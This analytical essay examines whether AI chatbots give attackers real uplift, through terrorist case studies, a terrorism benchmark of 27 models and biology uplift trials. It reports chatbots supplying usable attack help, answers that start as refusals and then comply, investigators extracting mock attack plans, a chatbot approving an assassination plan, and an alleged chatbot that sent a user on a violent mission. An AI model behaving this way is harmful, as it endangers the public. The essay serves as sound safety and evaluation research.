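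Ivins kept his access to the laboratory until November 2007, when the FBI searched his home, according to Rutgers NJMS. By then the army had tightened its rules, and staff who handle the most dangerous organisms now undergo regular medical, psychological and behavioural checks. These checks may prevent attacks, but they cannot explain why attacks were so rare under the old rules. Hundreds of people worked at Fort Detrick under those rules, and as far as anyone knows, at most one of them used its material to kill.

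Such a rare person is also hard to identify by screening. Suppose one laboratory worker in 10,000 would ever attack, and a test flags 90% of those workers and 5% of the rest. It would flag more than 500 harmless people for every dangerous one. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that no member of the panel believed a "bioterrorist profile" exists.

Police detection is a less likely explanation. If police were regularly stopping skilled plotters, the people they arrest should include many trained scientists. Yet only about a tenth of the people in Binder's companion database are known to have done postgraduate study in any subject. Fear of detection could still deter people with good careers, and this deterrence would not leave a record.

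The difficulty of making biological weapons probably protects the public from many people with biology doctorates. Most of them study subjects unrelated to weapons, and Aum's Endo failed even with training in a neighbouring field. Amodei goes further, saying that contagious agents were beyond Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum. This is well supported for Aum. But neither Kaczynski nor whoever sent the letters is known to have tried to obtain such an agent, so their cases do not show whether they could have succeeded.

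I think the rarity of motive explains most of the record, and difficulty is the second most important factor. Neither explanation requires ability and motive to be negatively correlated.

### Engineers among jihadists

Better evidence on the correlation comes from studying who becomes an extremist. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, collected biographies of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and 265 Islamists who had plotted or carried out attacks in the West. They looked at groups with other ideologies for comparison. In the table, the lower figure for higher education assumes that everyone whose education is unknown had no higher education.

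| Group | Members studied | Some higher education | Engineers among those whose subject is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Islamists, Muslim countries | 404 | 49% to 69% | 78 of 178 (44%) |
| Violent Islamists, West | 265 | 12% to 61% | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Non-Islamist Palestinian militants | 205 | At least 49% | 10 of 93 (11%) |
| Far right, Germany and Austria | 287 | At least 10% | 6 of 29 (21%) |

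In Muslim countries, the violent Islamists were far better educated than the people around them. Only about 12% of young people in the Arab world went on to higher education in the 1980s, when many of these men were students. Among the Islamists whose field of study is known, 44% were engineers, compared with 18% of male students in the same countries. Gambetta and Hertog describe engineers as three to four times as common as expected, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of engineers was about 2.4 times the expected share.

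The pattern in the West is different. Gambetta and Hertog think the true share of Western jihadists with higher education is near the bottom of the range, because journalists would probably have mentioned a degree and about a fifth of the plotters had criminal records. If so, Western jihadists were less educated than their neighbours, as we would expect from Amodei's argument. The few who had studied were still mostly engineers, though 22 people is a small sample.

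Amodei's point that difficult attacks select for able people does not explain the sample from Muslim countries well, because Gambetta and Hertog counted members of violent groups whether or not they had carried out a successful attack. They found no evidence for another explanation, that the groups generally recruited engineers for their technical skills, although three of the four pilots on September 11 had studied engineering. Most attacks used simple technology, a few specialists usually made the bombs, and many engineers in Hamas worked as managers. Groups with many engineers do not seem to have been more destructive than the IRA or the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, most of whose members had little education.

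Amodei's argument is mainly about biology, so the evidence on engineers bears on it only indirectly. The closest group in the data is people who had studied medicine, pharmacy or basic science. They made up 13% of the violent Islamists whose subject of study was known, compared with about 10% of male students in Egypt and Jordan. These figures don't suggest that scientific or medical training kept people out of violent groups, though the numbers are small and few of these people would have had the specialised skills Amodei has in mind.

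One of Gambetta and Hertog's two explanations for the number of engineers among radical Islamists is temperament. They think people who like order and clear answers are drawn to both engineering and radical Islamism. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46% of male engineers were both religious and politically conservative, a larger share than in any other field. Temperament would also fit the finding in *Engineers of jihad* that engineers are absent from the far left, where students of the humanities and social sciences are prominent.

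The other explanation is frustrated ambition. Many Middle Eastern countries trained engineers for good jobs that disappeared when their economies faltered. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could still find work, only 2 of the 20 violent Islamists whose field of study is known had studied engineering. Cherif (2016), reviewing their work, notes that this explanation fits Western radicals less well. For the Middle East, it is consistent with Benmelech and colleagues' finding that suicide bombers from Palestinian districts with higher unemployment were better educated.

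If frustrated ambition matters, the link between ability and motive depends partly on whether skilled people have good careers, and could change with the job market. Amodei's typical expert has a promising career and a lot to lose. Kaczynski had given up such a career nine years before his first bomb, and according to the Justice Department, Ivins thought he was about to lose his.

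## Attackers who used AI: the documented cases

Theodore Kaczynski spent more than seven years teaching himself to build bombs before one of them killed anyone. A beginner today can ask a chatbot questions at every step, and since January 2025 police in several countries have found that attackers and plotters consulted chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues that a lack of capability has always limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. Hementions that people who work to prevent extremism warn that AI is starting to close the gap between what extremists want to do and what they can do.

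There are now enough cases to begin checking this. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, mentions a tracker with more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, though many of the victims might have died even if the attackers had not used AI.

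We would expect the count of such cases to rise as more people use chatbots, even if AI made no difference. START recorded 332 terrorism incidents in the United States in 2025. If one in three perpetrators used chatbots, as many ordinary people do, investigators could find chat records in about 110 of those incidents even if AI caused none of them.

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, built a database of that year's cases and found that plotters used AI to learn about weapons and secrecy, to picture the planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation. To judge whether AI mattered in a case, we need to know what the person could already do, what they asked for, whether an ordinary search would have provided it, and whether the AI's help changed what happened. The table gives the best available answers for five attacks and attempted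 attacks.

| Attack | Existing ability | Help sought | Would search have served? | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Special forces training | Facts about explosives, ammunition and the law | Probably, for much of it | No sign of any |
| Israel, March 2025 | Enough for a knife attack | Unclear | Unclear | Probably little |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | A partner with supplies and notes | How to make a blast more powerful | Unclear | Possible |
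| Finland, May 2025 | Enough for a knife attack | Work on a manifesto and a plan | Only in part | Unclear |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Enough to use guns from home | Not public | Unclear | Unclear |

### Las Vegas, January 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself just before it exploded. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged. Police said they had "clear evidence" that ChatGPT had helped him plan the attack, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). The local sheriff called the use of AI a game-changer. According to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025), he said it was the first US case he knew of in which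 someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

Livelsberger had asked the chatbot about explosives, ammunition and what was legal in Arizona. A search engine would have given him the legal information and probably much of the rest. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), experts disagreed about whether the chatbot's part in the plan was a reason to worry about AI safety.

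He also had far more training than most of the attackers in the plot databases. He had been in the army since 2006 and had deployed twice to Afghanistan. Yet a federal explosives official said the device was less sophisticated than investigators would expect from someone with his experience (Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues, 2025, *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound*). In private chat groups, several soldiers from his branch wrote that their training could easily have allowed someone to cause catastrophic damage, and wondered whether he had mainly wanted attention (The Irish Times, 2025, *Soldier’s bomb in Tesla outside Trump hotel ‘could have been more lethal’*).

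The day after the explosion, the sheriff said Livelsberger had probably planned to do more damage. If so, the attack fell short for technical reasons, even though he had training and a chatbot. But in notes that officials described later that week, Livelsberger called the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country. If he meant that, he did roughly what he intended, and better advice would not have made him more dangerous. In either case, there is no sign that ChatGPT made the attack worse.

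### Palm Springs, May 2025

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025, is the case where AI is most likely to have contributed some skill. Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old who believed that people should not be born, drove a car bomb to the clinic and died in the explosion. It wrecked the building and injured four other people, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*. FBI officials said the site might be the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California.

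Prosecutors found records of Bartkus asking an AI chat application about explosives that January. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the conversation centred on how to make the most powerful blast. He was seeking technical skill in a subject where a mistake usually means failure.

But Bartkus also had human help. Three days after the conversation, Daniel Park, whom he had met through online forums, came to stay for two weeks. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges* alleges that Park had shipped Bartkus large quantities of material and that the two men ran experiments in the family's garage. Ding and colleagues report that Park had started buying supplies in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept handwritten technical notes at home.

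Bartkus therefore had what most lone plotters lack: a supplier, a second person's notes, somewhere to practise, and relatives who knew about the experiments but did not report them. The chatbot's answers may have improved his work, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the notes and the two weeks of practice. A trial might have revealed more, but Park died in custody in June 2025, so no jury considered the allegations against him.

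### Knives and guns

Other attackers used weapons that take little skill. In Finland in May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at his school after spending months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to an analysis cited by ASIS, an association of security professionals. The chatbot could edit his manifesto, which a search engine can't do, but many attackers wrote manifestos and plans before chatbots existed, and almost any teenager could have carried out the stabbing. If the chatbot mattered, it may have been because it kept him occupied with the plan for so long. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a similar case in Israel, where a teenager consulted ChatGPT before trying to stab an officer. That account comes from the research group MEMRI, not from a court.

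The deadliest of the five was in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. She had used ChatGPT, but OpenAI has said little about what for. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) mentions only unspecified uses that raised alarm about possible violence. One family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the attack, but no court has yet ruled on the claim.

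Because the conversations are not public, nobody outside the company and the investigation can say whether she asked for practical help, rehearsed a fantasy or talked about her state of mind. She took two guns from home, so she already had access to weapons, and many school shooters have killed as many people without a chatbot. Her case belongs in a count of attackers who used AI, but for now it is not evidence of uplift.

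Official secrecy creates the same difficulty in cases where nobody was hurt. French prosecutors charged a man in April 2026 over an alleged plot against the Louvre that involved ChatGPT. He denies planning an attack and says he was curious, according to the AI Incident Database. In late August, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the planning. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the Hague research centre ICCT, notes that the details remain concealed. Security agencies often withhold how a suspect used AI, according to DW, perhaps partly to avoid advertising what works.

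### Encouragement

Chatbots can also affect intent. On Christmas Day 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had told a chatbot "girlfriend" named Sarai that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth, and it had answered approvingly. A British court later convicted him of treason. Nothing suggests that Sarai taught him anything about weapons or the castle. At most it strengthened a wish he already had, as the Islamic State's remote coach did for Mohammed Daleel.

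A lawsuit against Google describes a more extreme case. In September 2025, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, drove to a storage facility near Miami airport, armed and in tactical gear. His father alleges that Gavalas believed Google's chatbot Gemini was conscious and in love with him, and that Gemini had sent him to intercept a truck carrying its robot body and to leave no witnesses. No truck came, and Gavalas killed himself three days later. Ingram, a former State Department counterterrorism official, stresses that the claims are unproven. Google says that Gemini repeatedly identified itself as AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis line.

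If the father's account is right, the chatbot gave Gavalas his motive. That would differ from the danger Amodei describes, in which the attacker already has a motive and AI adds the ability. It would mainly involve people who are already unwell, both as attackers and as victims. Gavalas had weapons and reached the right place, and other people were safe from him that night because his target did not exist.

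To show that a chatbot added skill, an investigator would have to find something the attacker could do after the conversation but not before. Evidence of encouragement would be a change in the attacker's resolve, which is harder to date. The two may also be mixed in a long conversation, since a clear answer to a technical question may make a person more confident about going ahead.

### Chat records as evidence and warning

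Most lone actors reveal their intentions to someone, and some now reveal them to a company that keeps records. In September 2026 an AI company contacted the FBI about a user, whom the FBI traced to Hungary. The FBI passed on the warning in the middle of the month, and by the 15th Hungarian police had detained a 16-year-old at his home in Győr on suspicion of threatening a terrorist act. According to Népszava's *Megbeszélte az AI-jal a 16 éves győri fiú, hogy tömeges atrocitásra készül*, he had discussed plans for mass violence with the AI.

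In Florida, OpenAI's safety systems flagged a 25-year-old bank analyst who had described in detail how he meant to abduct and kill his former girlfriend. Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He was also stalking her, so he was probably serious. He targeted one person, but the same systems would apply to someone planning a larger attack.

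The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the obvious counterexample. OpenAI's systems identified Van Rootselaar's account, and the company banned it in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it. The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* reports that she had another account, which OpenAI found only after police had named her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to DW. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more at the start of September. The survivors' main complaint, according to The New York Times (2026), is that OpenAI should have warned the police. That complaint concerns a missed chance of detection and does not depend on the chatbot having taught her anything.

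A company that reported every alarming conversation would also report many novelists and angry teenagers, for the same reason that psychological screening flags many harmless laboratory workers. It would also miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, because that leaves no record with any company. Reporting therefore works best against careless attackers, who are already the easiest to catch.

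Attackers' conversations with AI could show researchers how many people who chose knives or guns first wanted to do something harder, which the plot databases don't reveal. A chat log might show someone asking about one method, finding it too difficult and settling for another. So far, police and companies have published only summaries and a few extracts, mostly from cases that ended in an attack or an arrest. Evidence from prosecutions also comes out months or years after the events.

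### Organised groups

Until 2026, most evidence about groups suggested that they used AI for office work. Broekaert and Clarke trace the Islamic State's use of AI to about 2023, when supporters began making propaganda images with it. Supporters later produced videos with AI-generated newsreaders and used chatbots for translation. A pro-Islamic State outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely in August 2023, and in 2024 supporters argued over whether their religion permitted such tools.

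The group's official guidance on AI was thin. In June 2025 the magazine of its Afghan branch declared AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted the claim. The magazine's list of uses included thinking up ideas for a modest fashion business. Broekaret and Clarke judge that the articles showed a shallow understanding of AI. They expect AI to help only moderately with likely uses such as propaganda and planning, though they warn that small gains can add up.

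A study published in July 2026 found much more extensive use of AI in Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two main factions of Boko Haram, the Islamist insurgency in the country's north-east. According to HSToday's summary, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both factions used commercial chatbots to identify captured equipment, troubleshoot weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Foreign jihadists came to the camps to train selected commanders, and one session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up units that put questions to the chatbots and passed the answers up and down the chain of command.

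One of the clearest examples involves motorcycles rather than explosives. Fighters on motorcycles kept dying at the trenches around army bases, and a film scene gave them the idea of jumping across. They asked a chatbot how to do it. Ingram describes mechanics adjusting the motorcycles and riders practising over trenches of their own until they stopped falling in. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes a former member who said that the next time they attacked, they could jump. The chatbot provided the explicit knowledge, and the riders acquired the tacit knowledge through practice. An insurgency with its own territory can practise like that, but a plotter in a suburban house usually can't without the neighbours noticing.

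Former members also told Juelich that their explosives had become more powerful and that they had learned to attack with smaller, better coordinated units. These may be real gains in competence, but the evidence is testimony from 27 people, without chat logs or forensic work to support it. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the tools, so any who were interviewed were probably repeating what they had heard. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. The interviews mostly cover 2023 and 2024, when the chatbots were much weaker than they are now and had different safeguards.

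Boko Haram had been fighting since 2009 and already had experienced commanders and bomb-makers. It was competent and used AI to become somewhat better, which may be more common than AI transforming a helpless beginner. The units may also help a group retain knowledge when members die. Broekaret and Clarke note that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 because so many of its engineers had been killed. A chatbot could have replaced some of the engineers' factual knowledge, but not their practical experience.

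### What the chatbots will answer

Few real conversations are public, so some researchers have tested the chatbots directly. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a terrorism benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing AI models. It put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 leading models. About a third of the responses gave what the group called usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of responses they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

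The benchmark's most useful feature is its comparison with web search, which addresses the common objection that everything a chatbot provides is already online. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary on the results from the Combating Terrorism Center, explains the method. For each prompt, the testers ran equivalent web searches with an AI agent, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. On explosives and unconventional weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material.

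Someone had removed the safety training from two of the models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two raise the average only slightly. If each model answered the same number of prompts, the other 25 still gave usable help more than a quarter of the time. The average is a poor guide to what a typical user would be told, mainly because 23 of the 27 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, while most people use a few closed ones.

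Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative floor because each test was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the tests covered only 26 of 151 ways of misusing AI. Persistent users may well get more. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, November 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained help with two mock attack plans from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, which had been among the safest models in the benchmark.

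The models refused requests about explosives most often, around 80% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for edged weapons. Lack of skill has stopped more would-be bombers than other attackers, and knife attackers need little advice, so the refusals are concentrated roughly where they do the most good.

In both tests, people graded text. Nobody had to obtain anything, follow the instructions, notice a mistake, avoid the police or carry out an attack. Suppose a plotter has a 0.5 chance of getting the materials, a 0.1 chance of making the weapon work, a 0.4 chance of staying undetected and a 0.5 chance of not backing out. The overall chance of success is 1 in 100. An answer that doubled the chance of making the weapon work would raise the overall chance to 1 in 50. Each plot would still very likely fail, but a thousand such plotters would carry out an average of 20 successful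 attacks instead of 10.

*Guardrails Under Test* argues that people expect too much of a single answer. A chatbot that refuses to give the decisive instructions may still correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt or take the project seriously, and these small effects add up over a long exchange. That is plausible, and the Finnish case might be an example. But a conversation can also hinder an attacker, by warning them off or giving them confident errors, and no published case measures which effect is larger.

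*Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, makes the stronger claim that technical incompetence and poor logistics cause many terrorist failures and that better information can fix them. Its main example is the contrast between the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed 3 people at the scene, and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. The article attributes the difference largely to knowledge and planning. But it acknowledges that the Oklahoma City bombers had learned partly from army training, so the two attacks differed in more than the quality of the bombers' instructions.

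Real cases cannot show how much a chatbot's instructions matter, because nobody knows what Bartkus or Livelsberger would have done without a chatbot. Measuring this requires comparing two similar groups of beginners, one with AI and one without, on a task that is safe to let them finish.

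## Trials that gave novices AI help

In an *uplift trial*, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly split them into two groups and give both groups the same tasks. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and an AI model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

The random split matters because an attacker who consults a chatbot may also be more determined or better supplied than one who doesn't, as the Palm Springs bomber was. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, and it lets statisticians calculate how much of any remaining gap between the groups could be due to chance.

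Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they assign harmless laboratory work that requires some of the same skills, or ask for a written plan or answers to test questions. AI has helped much more with some of these tasks than with others.

### The Active Site trial

The most informative laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field. The full results are in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

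The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to produce but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

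The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The assessors didn't know which group the work came from, and the team had registered its main measure of success in advance.

That measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two other tasks tested measurement skills. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

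| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

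Only five people in the internet-only group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group grew the cells successfully, compared with 63% of the internet-only group, a significant difference. But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out after being randomly assigned to a group, and Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of finding a significant result by luck.

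After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. However, a few strong participants can put their group ahead at many steps, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. AI most likely helped a little.

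### What a null result at 5% can rule out

The trial did not detect an effect on the core tasks, but it did not rule one out. The 95% range for the ratio runs from AI cutting the chance of finishing by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The range for the difference in percentage points is more informative, running from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group would finish, and the results rule out a gain of that size.

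Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so its results do not rule out a doubling. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% in the share who finish.

About 95% of the people who had a mid-2025 chatbot did not finish the work in up to 156 hours of laboratory time. This is strong evidence that the chatbot did not make an ordinary novice competent at the work, but much weaker evidence about whether AI slightly raised a small chance of success. A slight increase could still matter if many people tried.

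The result surprised people who knew the field. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it in advance. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

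However, more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This complicates Danzig's explanation of Aum's failures, that growing organisms requires a hands-on feel. Growing organisms may well require that feel, but many of these novices acquired enough of it in eight weeks with a good laboratory and online videos.

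### How the novices used the AI

People in the AI group did use the tool, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what a healthy sample looks like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text.

The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA. The AI group requested materials for that task sooner than the others, but was no quicker to request the right ones. A specialist might have noticed the mistakes at once, but novices often discovered them only when their attempts failed.

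People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more successful at growing cells, but heavier use of the AI was not clearly linked to success. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work.

Between the second week and the eighth, the people using the AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People's estimates of how much AI has helped, or would help, may therefore be unreliable.

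### Written plans and test questions

Anthropic's own measurements from the same period seem to suggest the opposite. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 they showed AI might already be helping substantially in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success." The company cited this evidence when it put stronger protections on its model Claude Opus 4.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. Amodei does not specify which measurements he means, but if they were of this kind, a doubling means a much better mark for a written plan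 that nobody had to carry out.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small study in which Anthropic put people in a real laboratory and found no uplift from AI. It reports that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. A trial has little chance of detecting an improvement if nearly everyone succeeds, because AI has little room to improve the results, or if nearly everyone fails.

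Tests done entirely on a computer ("in silico") show the largest gains. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they had studied subjects such as English and philosophy. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer tasks, usually one each.

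One of the eight tests in that study was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in spring 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in virology, some shown in images, and are meant to test knowledge that people normally gain at the bench. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Jasper Götting, who helped develop the test, suggests that some knowledge seems tacit only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. An AI model can hold that many facts. If he is right, part of what people call tacit knowledge is explicit knowledge that is hard to collect, though that would not apply to steady hands or a practised eye.

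The test caused alarm in 2025 but now does little to distinguish new models from one another. Experts averaged about 22%. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests from April 2026, gives 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial, explains in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that companies could use such tests to help rule out a danger while models scored below experts. Once models had passed the experts, a high score could not show whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory.

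### Why the results differ

A test question supplies the relevant facts and needs one answer, while laboratory work goes on for days and requires the person to notice that something has gone wrong before asking for help.

The scoring differs too. A written plan can earn twice the marks and still contain a mistake that would ruin it. *RSP Evaluations* reports that people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes in a virology planning exercise, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. If mistakes occurred at random and any one of them would ruin the plan, the chance of a plan with none would rise tenfold, from about 1 in 735 to about 1 in 74. Almost every plan would still fail, and nobody in the exercise produced a complete one. Such averages are also noisy, as people using Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, made only 5.6 critical mistakes.

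Skill at using the model probably explains much of the rest. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, with the right terms and relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. METR therefore describes trials like Active Site's as measuring both what the model can do and how well people can draw it out. People who had used AI for years, or had better tools built around it, might have done better than students with four hours of training.

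Amodei's figure and the Active Site result both concern models from mid-2025, so differences between models are a poor explanation for the contrast. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because a doubling is well within Active Site's range for the core tasks and a tripling is just outside it.

### Experts and novices with newer models

Models have advanced a great deal since the trial, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of late 2026. Part of the problem is that such trials are slow. According to METR, setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR recommends running such trials about every six months.

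Most of the newer evidence is about planning and design, and comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Transformer's review of exercises with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found that the models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices. The models agreed too readily with users, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement.

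By June 2026 Anthropic was more worried about its models, particularly when skilled people used them. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. It still thought the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than before. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* adds that the public version of the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

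In the September tests of Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. In a separate exercise, five teams had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Each team had one biologist with a doctorate and one specialist in using AI. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team with a general microbiologist beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure.

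This suggests that AI can make up for much of the gap between one trained biologist and another, including the kind Aum's lead biologist had. But the exercise ended with a plan, and every team had the model, so there was no control group to show how much it added. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but such impressions can be unreliable, as the Active Site participants showed.

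People with less relevant expertise did worse. When Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to attempt a harmful design with Mythos 5.1, reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The fellows found they needed subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. Across the exercises, the model tended to start with an over-optimistic plan and dismiss real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who didn't know how to challenge it carried more of its mistakes into their plans.

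The newest results are similar. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the models on 9 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from their system card. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of specialists wrote the best one. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. Mowshowitz agrees that this model has probably not crossed a dangerous threshold, but doubts that such exercises would identify in advance a model that had crossed one.

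*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique of the September evidence, points out that this evidence may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Of those three chemists, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero. The review also objects that Anthropic did not ask outsiders to check its conclusions.

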